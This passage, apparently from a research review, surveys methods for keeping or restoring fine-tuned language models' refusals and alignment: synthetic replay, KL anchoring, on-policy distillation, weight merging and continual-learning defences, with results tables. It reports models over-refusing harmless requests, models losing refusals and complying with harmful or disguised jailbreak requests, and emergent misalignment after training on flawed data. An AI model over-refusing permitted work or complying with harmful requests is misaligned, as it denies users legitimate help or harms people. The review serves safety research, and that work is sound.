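Mixing the original safety data back into OLMo 2's fine-tuning data gave 0.60%, so the synthetic data worked at least as well as the original. The original data had an advantage because it included training examples from two of the four datasets that supplied the test prompts. But ordinary SFT had raised OLMo 2's rate by only 0.35 points, so there was little damage to prevent.

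The BeaverTails results suggest that a public safety dataset isn't always a good substitute for the missing data. Fang and colleagues attribute the poor results to low-quality or noisy examples. Aegis worked well for three of the models but made OLMo 2 worse.

Qwen2.5 improved much less than Llama 3. Before fine-tuning, it gave unsafe answers to 41.5% of prompts from WildJailbreak, which includes requests disguised to get past refusals, compared with under 7% in each of the other three test sets. The requests in GR-SAP are mostly undisguised, so Qwen may not have learned to recognise the disguises from them. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3's rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak fell below 1% during training on school maths.

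GR-SAP usually changed accuracy on the new task by less than a point. The main exception was Mistral on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Its accuracy was 82.4% with ordinary SFT and 73.1% with GR-SAP. The standard deviation over three runs was 8.5 points, so one run may have scored far below the others. Mistral also lost about four points on the medical questions.

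More replay did not help. When synthetic examples made up 30% of the mix, Llama 3's rate on WildJailbreak after training on school maths rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data adds noise. Alternatively, the revised answers may have run out. A 30% share would require 1,075 of them, and fewer than 20,000 requests, with under 10% of answers unsafe, might not yield that many after filtering. The additional examples would then be refusals the model already gave reliably.

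### Behaviour the model rarely writes about

If the model never samples synthetic prompts about a subject, the first part of the divergence is infinite. Training then protects the model's behaviour on that subject only through whatever generalises from the other subjects.

Unguided sampling can leave a replay set with too few examples of rare subjects. Xu and colleagues ran a safety classifier over their Magpie data and found that less than 1% was potentially harmful. At that rate, a replay set of 1,000 examples would contain fewer than ten about harmful subjects, probably too few to cover weapons, fraud and self-harm. Prompts about the model's identity would be rarer still. If a model wrote prompts in the proportions of Olmo 3's SFT mix, a set of 1,000 would contain an average of 0.13 about its identity, so most sets of that size would have none. Barbero and colleagues found uneven coverage,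 which suggests that real samples may be even less representative.

Asking for topics solves this for the topics on the list. GR-SAP's list covers crime, abuse, discrimination and similar subjects, but not admitting ignorance or standing firm when a user pushes back. Fang and colleagues suggest the method could extend to other parts of alignment. A fine-tuner could ask the old model for questions nobody can answer, or for conversations in which a user insists on a mistake, and then replay its responses. They would still have to think of each behaviour in advance, and would have no way of knowing what they had missed.

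### Replaying the model's faults

Without revision, synthetic replay also copies the old model's faults, such as complying with some harmful requests or stating a common myth as fact.

The sampling settings can also exaggerate the old behaviour. Fang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens likelier, and at each step kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Suppose a model's first word decides whether it refuses, and it refuses a certain request 98% of the time. Under these settings, every sampled answer would be a refusal. This removes occasional mistakes, but it also removes occasional good behaviour when the model usually gets something wrong. Sampling from the whole vocabulary at a temperature of 1 avoids this.

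Fang and colleagues tested GR-SAP with and without revision. For OLMo 2 it made little difference, because the model gave few unsafe answers to begin with. For Llama 3, almost all of the benefit depended on it:

| Llama 3 | Average harmful-response rate |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.73% |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.28% |
| Replay of the model's own answers, unfiltered | 5.91% |
| Replay with unsafe answers removed | 4.99% |
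| Replay with unsafe answers revised | 0.58% |

Pure synthetic replay, which replays the model's own answers, hardly improved on ordinary SFT, although the same idea has worked for general skills. The weight of 0.11 may have been too small, or the prompts may have been too different from the disguised requests in the test.

### Does an outside judge preserve values or change them?

For preservation, the best result in that table is 4.99%, which is closest to the original 3.73%. The revised version refuses far more than the original Llama 3 did. Some fine-tuners will want that, especially for a model like Mistral, which originally gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the test prompts. But the revision replaces the old model's standard for what is unsafe with WildGuard's. WildGuard also scored the final models, so any kind of answer it wrongly classifies as unsafe would bias the comparison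 in favour of the revised version over the original. Fang and colleagues checked WildGuard against a second classifier only on the models before fine-tuning, and they did not test for over-refusal.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, provide evidence on what such a test might show. They trained adapters on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another, and mixed 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. They took the safety examples from a public dataset and kept only requests that the old model already handled correctly. The 500 included 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests that looked harmful, with helpful answers.

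They trained on these examples in two ways. The first was ordinary training on the dataset's answers. The second replaced those answers as targets with the old model's raw scores for every possible next token, much as KL anchoring does. The table shows the results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. The over-refusal figures come from a difficult set of harmless requests.

| Replay method | Mistral, harmful-response rate | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama 3, harmful-response rate | Llama 3, over-refusal |
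|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before fine-tuning) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Training on the supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the old model | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on the supplied answers nearly eliminated harmful responses, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the harmless requests. Llama 3 already refused most requests in this set, but on an easier set its over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. This happened even though the old model had handled the replayed requests correctly and almost a third of the examples showed the model helping. Scores on the three tasks stayed about the same with every method, so a fine-tuner who checked only those scores would not have noticed the extra refusals.

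Matching the old model kept both rates within about six percentage points of where they started. Llama 3 therefore still refused three-quarters of the difficult harmless requests, a fault it had before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning largely removed that fault, but it also removed many of the refusals worth keeping.

GR-SAP may cause more over-refusal than these experiments did, because it doesn't deliberately include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Including more of them seems to reduce it. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share of these requests from 30% to 50% in two of the Mistral experiments, over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points, but the harmful-response rate rose by 1 to 6 points.

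A fine-tuner who wants to keep the old model's judgement could combine the two approaches by asking the old model to write harmful and harmless requests on a list of topics, then training the new model to match the old model's probabilities on the answers. This would need no outside judge or safety dataset, which puts it at level three of the four levels of "data-free". Marek and colleagues found that such matching worked for general skills on text the model wrote itself, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that it worked for refusals on public prompts. Neither team tested it for refusals on prompts the model wrote itself.

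## Can lost behaviour be restored after fine-tuning?

A company has to plan replay and KL anchoring before training starts, but it often notices the damage only afterwards, when it tests the new model. The model has learned the new material but ignores instructions or answers requests it used to refuse. If the company still has the old weights, it can use the old model as a teacher or restore some of those weights.

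### Learning from the old model's scores

On-policy distillation trains the fine-tuned model on text it writes itself, with the old model scoring every token:

1. The fine-tuned model answers a prompt, which can come from a public dataset.
2. The old model processes the same prompt and answer, and computes the probability it would have given each token.
3. Each token receives the score ln P_old − ln P_new.
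4. Training makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely.

Averaged over many answers, the score is the negative of the new-to-old KL divergence (reverse KL), so raising it brings the new model back towards the old one. The method needs only the old weights and some prompts, so it is at level three of the four levels of "data-free".

Suppose the first token decides whether the model refuses, and fine-tuning has lowered the refusal rate for some request from 98% to 60%. Each token's score is the log ratio of its probability before fine-tuning to its current probability. A token that begins a refusal scores ln(0.98/0.60) ≈ 0.49, and one that begins to comply scores ln(0.02/0.40) ≈ −3.00. Training on these scores therefore favours refusing until the rate is back at 98%, where both scores are zero.

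The method is weaker for behaviour that the model has almost entirely lost. If the refusal rate had fallen to 0.1%, the push on the log-odds of refusing would be nearly 80 times weaker than at a rate of 60%, because the model would hardly ever write a refusal for the old model to score. SFT on refusals written by the old model doesn't have this problem, so a fine-tuner could start with SFT and switch to distillation once refusals reappear.

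### The company-documents experiment

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, reports the best-known experiment on this kind of repair. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions. It started from Qwen3-8B and evaluated the model on questions about the documents and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

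The team didn't have Qwen's original data, so they had Qwen3-8B answer prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of chats and instructions, and mixed its answers with the documents. After training on this mix, they distilled from the original Qwen3-8B, using Tulu 3 prompts and no documents.

| Stage | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
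| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored four of the six points that the 70/30 model had lost in instruction following. Its score on the documents also rose by five points, which Thinking Machines attribute to transfer from better chat skills. But the chat data had already prevented most of the loss, as the model trained only on documents lost 40 points. The team give no result for distilling that model, so the experiment doesn't show whether distillation could reverse a loss that large.

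No mixture of documents and chat data preserved the original instruction-following score of 85%, although mixtures with at least 30% chat data kept most of it. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, the score eventually stopped dropping and began to recover, but never fully. Low-rank adapters learned less about the documents and still lost instruction following. Chat answers from Qwen3-8B, the model being fine-tuned, preserved the old behaviour better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B.

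#### Training on a model's own answers

Instruction following declined even when the training set was all chat, with every answer written by the original model. In a closer test, Qwen3-32B was trained on its own answers to Tulu 3 prompts. In theory this should change nothing, because the model already assigns these answers the right probabilities and the average gradient is zero, but every useful learning rate lowered the instruction-following score.

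Thinking Machines suggest that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution by chance, so the first updates move the model a little. The saved answers then no longer match what the model would write, and the errors can build up. On-policy distillation avoids this by collecting new answers from the model at every step and comparing them with a fixed teacher.

Synthetic replay with ordinary SFT can itself cause some of the drift it is meant to prevent. This is consistent with Marek and colleagues' finding that the next-token loss on a model's own text is noisier than a KL penalty on the same text.

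### How well does the repair work on other tasks?

Shenfeld and colleagues, who call this repair re-invocation, and Chavan and colleagues, who call it ReInvoke, both compared it with their own methods. The first three rows below come from Shenfeld and colleagues, who used Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 65.5 on prior capabilities before training. The other rows come from Chavan and colleagues, who used Qwen3-8B, which started at 81.0 on a different set of tests.

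| New data | Prior capability, SFT | Prior capability, repaired | New task, before | New task, SFT | New task, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 53.4 | 60.2 | 32.1 | 66.2 | 66.0 |
| Tool use | 56.0 | 63.7 | 42.9 | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| Medicine (Qwen2.5) | 60.2 | 62.6 | 30.1 | 35.5 | 35.6 |
| Science | 55.5 | 70.3 | 60.2 | 77.6 | 68.4 |
| Finance (FinQA) | 23.7 | 22.5 | 70.5 | 72.3 | 72.2 |
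| Pathology | 34.7 | 73.7 | 78.3 | 80.4 | 77.6 |
| Medicine (Qwen3) | 36.3 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 72.9 | 71.6 |

On Qwen2.5, the repair recovered between 45% and 81% of what the model had lost and barely reduced its performance on the new task. On Qwen3, the model solved none of the coding problems after medical training, but solved 86.6% of them after the repair, close to the original 91.5%. However, the repair also made the Qwen3 science model lose more than half of what it had learned, and left the pathology model slightly worse at pathology than before any training.

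The repair failed completely on the finance model. Four of the five prior-capability scores and accuracy on the new task all moved by less than a point, so the repair seems to have barely changed the model. This suggests a problem with the training run more than it shows that the old skills were gone. Chavan and colleagues don't give the settings they used. The damaged model's answers may have gone wrong so early that the old model's scores for the remaining tokens were of little use.

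The choice of teacher also affects how much a model forgets. In *OPDArena* (2026), base models learned a task by on-policy distillation from copies of themselves that had already learned it. Qwen3-8B lost 4.1 points on other tests when its teacher had been trained by SFT, but gained 0.8 when its teacher had been trained by reinforcement learning. It learned the task about equally well from both. A student can evidently forget what its teacher forgot, so a company that updates its model repeatedly should distil from the original, or from a later version that has passed the same tests.

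### Merging old and new weights

A much cheaper repair is to average the two sets of weights:

θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_old + λ θ_new

Averaging the old and new weights, with a weight of λ on the new ones, gives the old model at λ = 0 and the new model at λ = 1. For a low-rank adapter, this is the same as multiplying the adapter's weight update by λ. The averaging needs no data, but choosing λ normally requires some test examples from the new task.

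Moving the weights partway back to their old values can restore a more than proportionate share of the lost refusals. In the example above, the log-odds of refusing fell from 3.89 to 0.41. If the log-odds change linearly between the two models, they are 2.15 at the halfway point (λ = 0.5), a refusal rate of about 90%. Undoing half of the weight change would then recover more than three-quarters of the lost refusals.

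*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested this on adapters trained on four kinds of harmless data. The table gives harmful-response rates on 330 harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 1.2% for Llama 3 8B and 9.1% for Qwen2.5 7B.

| New data | Llama 3, SFT | Llama 3, merged | Qwen2.5, SFT | Qwen2.5, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
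| Reasoning | 12.4% | 6.4% | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Medical conversations | 38.9% | 4.1% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Code | 11.7% | 4.3% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Tool use | 3.5% | 2.4% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

On a second set of harmful requests, merging cut the medical Llama model's rate from 30.1% to 0.3%. Scores on the new tasks mostly stayed level or rose slightly. Merging also brought Llama's instruction following close to its original level. It helped Qwen much less, though Qwen had lost little safety on three of the four tasks.

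Farn and colleagues chose λ by performance on the new task, without looking at safety. With λ chosen the same way, two more elaborate merging methods left the medical Llama model's harmful-response rate at 23% to 24%. The difference from simpler merging may come from the value of λ each method ended up with. A fine-tuner should test refusals at several values before settling on one.

Merging also undoes changes that the fine-tuner might want to keep. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) tested merging on Llama 3.2 3B. Fine-tuning on one task had lowered the model's school maths score from 72.2 to 70.6 and raised its MMLU score from 34.7 to 56.6. Merging brought the maths score back to 72.0 but lowered MMLU to 38.6. The score on the fine-tuning task rose slightly, from 57.7 to 58.3.

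#### Applying the repair only to some prompts

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, avoid this trade-off by leaving the fine-tuned weights alone. They attach a small side network that adds a correction to the model's final internal state:

h_repaired = h + g(x) × correction

The gate g(x) depends on the prompt x. Training pushes it towards 1 for general prompts and towards 0 for prompts from the new field, where the model should keep its new skills.

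A second network generates this side network from the average difference between the old and new models' internal states on 150 general prompts. Training the second network requires existing repairs for other models fine-tuned from the same base, and the experiments used nine. On three new fields, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' general score and kept 99.5% of their own score in the new field.

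Tang and colleagues didn't test refusals, and the gate could interfere with them. If a user asks a hospital's model, in clinical language, about poisoning someone, the gate may treat the question as a medical prompt and switch the repair off.

### Transplanting neurons

A fine-tuner can also put back only the weights that matter most for safety. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NLSR*, do this in three steps:

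1. Build a reference model that is safer than the original. If W₀ are the weights after SFT and Wₐ the weights after preference training, the reference is Wₐ + β(Wₐ − W₀), which continues in the direction that preference training took.
2. Use safety examples, consisting of prompts and good answers, to find the weights that contribute most to those answers. By default the method selects 20% of them.
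3. Compare these weights with the fine-tuned model's, layer by layer, and copy them across mainly in the layers where they differ most.

The method requires no further training, but it does need safety examples and weights from two stages of alignment. Most developers don't publish the intermediate weights, though Olmo's do. Because the reference model is exaggerated, the goal is to make the model safer than the original, which could increase over-refusal.

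Yi and colleagues aligned Llama 3 8B themselves with 2,000 preference examples, then trained it to classify film reviews, with harmful examples making up 1% to 30% of the data. The transplant lowered the average harmful-response rate from 61.1% to 22.8% without reducing accuracy on the reviews. Safe LoRA lowered it only to 53.1%. When the original alignment used SFT alone, the transplant lowered the rate only from 53.3% to 46.6%.

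These experiments all involve harmful training data and a weakly aligned model, so they don't show how well the method would work on an ordinary company's model. Lee and colleagues found that training can compensate for frozen layers by changing others. Transplanting the same weights avoids this problem because it happens after training has finished, though further fine-tuning could still undo it.

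### Curvature-aware restoration

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, argue that fine-tuning displaces safety behaviour without erasing it, so that a small, well-chosen change can bring it back. Their method raises the model's loss on harmful text while limiting the damage to the new task:

maximise L_harmful(θ), subject to L_task(θ) ≤ L_task(θ_new) + 0.1

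The direction of each update is

Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harmful

where H is the curvature of the task loss, or how sharply that loss rises as the weights move. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the gradient is the same in both, the update moves 100 times as far in the second. It therefore makes most of its changes where the new task is least sensitive. H is far too large to compute exactly, so the method estimates it from a series of gradients and works only on the adapter's weights.

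The procedure uses about 300 harmful requests and several hundred examples from the new task. It does not use the old model's answers, so it belongs at level four.

After adapter training on Dolly's everyday instructions, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 25.5% of requests, up from 1.4%. The repair reduced this to 3.0% but raised the loss on the new task from 1.2 to 1.3. For Qwen 2.5, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.5%. Fully fine-tuned models were harder to repair, with Llama 3.1's rate falling from 42.0% to 10.5%.

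The repair worked less well on a harder test, in which Bach and colleagues started each answer with a few words of compliance. The original Llama went on to give harmful answers 47.4% of the time, the fine-tuned model 78.4%, and the repaired model 63.0%. The repair removed about half of the damage, compared with more than nine-tenths on ordinary requests.

#### Displaced or erased?

The main evidence for displacement is a correlation. Bach and colleagues measured each model's loss on a set of harmful examples before and after fine-tuning, and found correlations of 0.85 to 0.995. For other kinds of text, the correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.86.

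This is weaker support than it seems. The harmful examples come from a set of instructions without answers, so the loss may mostly reflect how unusual each request looks, which has little to do with whether the model refuses it. The correlation was also 0.995 for the Llama model that had started giving harmful answers to a quarter of requests, so it can't be a good guide to whether refusals remain.

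The success of the repair doesn't answer the question either. Each update raises the loss on harmful text, but it also shrinks the adapter slightly, which moves the model back towards its original weights much as merging does. Simpler methods that raised this loss more were less effective, and one left the harmful-response rate at 22.0%.

The earlier experiments give better evidence for displacement, because the fine-tuned models still had an internal signal towards refusing, or refused again once researchers copied in a single layer's state. The return of coding ability in Qwen3 also fits, although the old model was used to teach it. A useful control would give the same amount of distillation to a model that never had the behaviour. If that model learned much more slowly, the fine-tuned model must have kept something.

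### When is repair better than prevention?

On the present evidence, a fine-tuner who can choose between preventing the loss and repairing it afterwards will usually do better with prevention. In the Qwen3-8B experiments, Subspace Tuning without a refresh preserved more prior capability than SFT followed by repair on all four kinds of data. Excluding finance, where the repair failed, prior capability still averaged 78.7 with Subspace Tuning and 73.1 with SFT and repair. Subspace Tuning was also more accurate on three of the four new tasks.

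Shenfeld and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning followed by a repair needs two training stages and can take longer overall than self-distillation during fine-tuning.

Repair makes more sense when the damage has already happened, for example when a company buys a fine-tuned model and can still download the original. It also suits training that has to change the model a lot, since strong protection can stop the model from learning enough. Repairing the model afterwards also lets the fine-tuner test it first and choose prompts for the behaviour it lost. Merging takes little effort, so it is worth trying first.

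The two approaches also work together, as the company-documents experiment showed. Thinking Machines propose alternating between training on new material and distilling from an earlier version, which would let a company keep updating its model. The company would have to repeat the distillation after each update, because further fine-tuning can cause the same damage again.

### Do refusals come back with instruction following?

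None of the distillation experiments tested the repaired models on harmful requests. Their closest measure of values was the honesty test TruthfulQA, on which Qwen2.5-7B originally scored 47.9. Its score fell to 36.8 after chemistry training, and the repair raised it to 45.2. The repair also raised the score from 37.5 to 49.1 after tool-use training, but only from 39.8 to 42.3 after medical training.

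Refusals may recover as well, since merging restored both refusals and instruction following in Llama 3. But merging uses no prompts that could favour one over the other, while distillation depends on its prompts. Almost any chat prompt lets the old model correct how the new one follows instructions, but only a harmful request directly tests whether the new model refuses. Thinking Machines used 64 prompts in each batch, so if 1% of the prompts were harmful, about half of the batches would contain none.

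As with KL anchoring, a fine-tuner could add public harmful requests and similar harmless ones to the prompts. This is a small change to a method that already works for instruction following, but it still needs a test on refusals.

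## Which methods do best when tested side by side?

Most papers compare a new method with ordinary fine-tuning and a few competing methods. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compares six older methods on the same model. All six come from continual learning, the study of how networks learn tasks one after another. The three that protected refusals best used stored examples of the original safety data, which most fine-tuners don't have.

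### Six methods on one model

The team started with the base version of Llama 2 7B and aligned it on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, with helpful answers. Because the team chose this data, they could give it to any method that needed the original data.

They then trained rank-8 adapters on 5,000 school maths problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python tasks. Three of the methods stored safety examples, 250 for maths and reviews and 500 for code:

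- **Dark Experience Replay (DER)** also stores the aligned model's raw score for every possible next token in each saved answer, and penalises changes to those scores.
- **A-GEM** compares the gradient on the new data with the gradient on the stored examples. If they conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the update.
- **Refresh Learning** trains on new and stored examples together, but before each step it makes a small, noisy update that undoes some earlier learning.

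The other three were elastic weight consolidation (EWC), Learning without Forgetting and MagMax. EWC penalised changes to the weights that were important for the safety training, as measured by Fisher information. Learning without Forgetting kept the model's last internal state close to the aligned model's on the new data. MagMax merged the weight changes from safety training and from the new task by keeping the larger change for each weight.

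The table gives the harmful-response rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, and the score on the new task.

| Method | Maths: harmful | Maths: score | Reviews: harmful | Reviews: score | Code: harmful | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8 | 6.2% | 95.4 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8 | 1.6% | 92.2 | 8.7% | 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8 | 2.2% | 90.4 | 9.3% | 14.6 |
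| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4 | 2.1% | 94.5 | 4.3% | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6 | 1.6% | 95.4 | 0.4% | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.7% | 94.4 | 0.5% | 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0 | 0.2% | 87.3 | 0.0% | 20.1 |

EWC did poorly even though its Fisher information came from the right task. It failed to prevent most of the damage to refusals from maths training, and on code it reduced the model's score by more than half. A stronger penalty might have protected refusals better after maths training, but it would probably have made the code result worse.

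Learning without Forgetting did much better and used no stored examples, but its maths score was the lowest in the table, so some of its protection may have come from learning less.

Plain fine-tuning also did unusually severe damage. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained adapters for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on the same maths dataset, its rate rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. A model aligned on just 10,000 examples probably loses its refusals more easily than a released chat model, so these results may overstate how much any of the methods would help a typical fine-tuner.

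### How Dark Experience Replay works

DER trains on the new data and the stored examples at the same time, with the loss

L = L_new + λ × (average of (s_new − s_old)²)

where s_old is the saved score for a token and s_new is the current model's score. The model turns these scores into probabilities. DER is therefore a close relative of KL anchoring on harmful prompts, but it protects confident refusals more strongly.

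Suppose fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of refusing by 1. The old-to-new KL divergence is 0.12 nats if the model used to refuse half the time, but only 0.0007 nats if it used to refuse 99.9% of the time. DER penalises both changes equally because the difference in scores is the same.

Saving the scores takes a lot of space. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so 250 answers of 200 tokens each produce 1.6 billion scores, or 3.2 GB at two bytes per score. A fine-tuner could instead keep the reference model and recompute the scores during training.

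### Harmful data and over-refusal

Alssum and colleagues repeated the maths experiment with harmful examples making up 10%, 20% or 30% of the new data. They also tested Lisa, an earlier defence that alternates between training on safety examples and training on the new data while limiting how far the weights move. The over-refusal figures were measured after training with 10% harmful data and averaged over three sets of harmless requests.

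| Method | Harmful responses, 10% | Harmful responses, 20% | Harmful responses, 30% | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% | 1.3% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% | 3.0% |
| Lisa | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 18.0% |
| DER | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 14.4% |

A-GEM's rate rose from 0.9% with harmless data to 16.6% with 10% harmful data. Simply mixing safety examples into the training set gave a rate of 5.8%.

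The over-refusal rate was 14.4% for DER and 3.0% for Learning without Forgetting, but there is no figure for the aligned model before fine-tuning. DER may have accurately preserved the behaviour of a model that already refused about 14% of these harmless requests, or it may have made the model more cautious if the original rate was closer to 3%.

The results for Learning without Forgetting need checking. In the main tables, its harmful-response rates on the three tasks are 2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%, both with harmless data and with 10% harmful data. The task scores are also identical for maths and reviews, and differ only for code. A separate table gives 2.8% for harmless maths data, so there may have been two real sets of runs, but it would be surprising if 500 harmful examples made so little difference when 1,000 raised the rate to 55.6%. If the 10% figures are a copying error, the method may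 already fail with 10% harmful data.

### Does DER need the original examples?

DER needed very few safety examples. After maths training with 10% harmful data, its harmful-response rate was 3.5% with 50 examples and 2.3% with 250. These examples came from the data that had aligned the model, so this experiment can't show whether substitutes would work.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested DER, a replay method that matches the old model's raw scores, using 500 public examples. It kept Mistral and Llama 3 close to their original behaviour. They also tested Gemma 2 9B, with the tasks in a single order. Its harmful-response rate was 2.1% before training, 15.4% after ordinary training and 2.1% after training with DER. Over-refusal on difficult harmless requests rose only from 79.0% to 82.4%.

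A fine-tuner can therefore use DER without the original data if suitable public prompts exist and the old model handles them well. The public examples in these experiments covered harmful requests and harmless ones that resembled them, so the results provide little evidence about whether DER preserves honesty or character.

### Defences against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues compared methods for preventing emergent misalignment. In addition to a KL penalty on the new data, they tested:

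- **Feature distance**, a penalty on changes to the internal states at every fifth layer.
- **Persona vectors**, which are directions in a model's internal states that correspond to a trait. The team found one for "evil" by comparing the model's states under an evil system prompt and a helpful one. They added this vector during training, so that the weights had less need to learn the trait, and removed it afterwards.
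- **Inoculation prompting**, which tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant. The flawed answers then fit the instruction, and the model gets its normal prompt when people use it.
- **Interleaving**, which mixes harmless chat examples from a public dataset into the new data.

The comparison also included two variants of interleaving. One selected the examples expected to be most useful, and the other replaced the dataset's answers with the original model's own.

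The table averages the results for Qwen2.5-7B over the four flawed datasets, which covered code, law, medicine and security. All the interleaving methods added 5% extra data. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model rated it both harmful and coherent. The last column shows how often the model gave misaligned answers in the field it was trained on.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained field |
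|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Feature distance | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Interleaving, own answers | 2.4% | 12.9% | 37.2% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |

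Penalising feature distance had almost no effect at any of the strengths tested, from 0.01 to 1. The penalty may have been too weak, since Learning without Forgetting also penalises changes to internal states and had a large effect in the previous comparison.

Using the model's own answers prevented about as much misalignment as using the dataset's answers, and the model stayed more coherent. In Qwen2.5-32B, incoherent answers averaged 1.8% with the model's own answers and 7.4% with the dataset's. Using the model's own answers requires only public prompts and the old model.

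#### The task that the KL penalty blocked

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether each defence let the model learn harmless tasks, using arithmetic problems in which the operators had new meanings. In the simplest version, plus and times were swapped, so 4 + 2 equalled 8. Ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, and most defences did about as well. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0%, 1% and 0%, although it scored 48% on ordinary arithmetic.

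The original model gives 6 almost all of the probability as the answer to 4 + 2, which probably explains the failure. Suppose it gave 8 a probability of one in ten billion. With the new-to-old penalty at the strength used here, 0.1, the loss for that token is lowest when the new model gives 8 a probability of about 44%. The model would still be more likely to answer 6, but a problem with several steps gives it several chances to go wrong.

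The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without. It is more likely to cause trouble when a company's data contradict something the model predicts with high confidence, for example by giving a standard code a new meaning.

Persona vectors failed in reinforcement learning. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on school maths raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%, but accuracy fell to 38% when the team added the persona vector for evil at the strength used in the main experiments. Interleaving and inoculation prompting did not reduce the accuracy gain.

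#### Why selected data came out ahead

Kaczér and colleagues judged selected interleaving the best method overall because it prevented nearly all emergent misalignment without blocking any of the tasks. They chose examples by the score

(loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents extreme scores when the aligned model's loss is close to zero. If an answer has a loss of 0.8 under the aligned model and 1.2 under the misaligned ones, it scores about 0.5. A model with a harmful persona fits high-scoring examples badly, so adding them to the training data makes that persona a worse way to lower the total loss. The team also removed refusals, because they ranked highly but made answers to ordinary questions less coherent.

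This selection needs a public chat dataset and several models deliberately misaligned by training on other flawed datasets. Scoring 10,000 candidates takes an estimated 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 for 100 fine-tuning runs. That is a small expense for a company offering fine-tuning to many customers, but a hospital fine-tuning one model would first have to obtain harmful datasets and train harmful models.

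The ranking also reflects Kaczér and colleagues' preference for defences that still let a model learn the flawed answers in the field it is trained on. The persona vector and the KL penalty look better for a hospital that doesn't know its medical data are bad, because both reduced misaligned answers in the trained field as well as elsewhere.

They also did better in the larger model. In Qwen2.5-32B, the average rate of misaligned answers to general questions was 30.3% without protection, 4.5% with 5% selected data, 2.8% with the KL penalty and 0.6% with the persona vector. Raising the share of selected data to 50% lowered its rate to 0.3%. Each figure for the two Qwen models comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

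### Methods that use no safety data

Bach and colleagues compared their method of choosing training examples with several others that need no safety data. They trained adapters on everyday instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table gives the harmful-response rate averaged over the four stages and three runs.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
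|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Randomly chosen examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Examples with moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The KL penalty did little to preserve refusals, although a similar penalty had prevented most emergent misalignment. The new data in the refusal experiment were harmless, so a penalty on that data had no harmful change to prevent.

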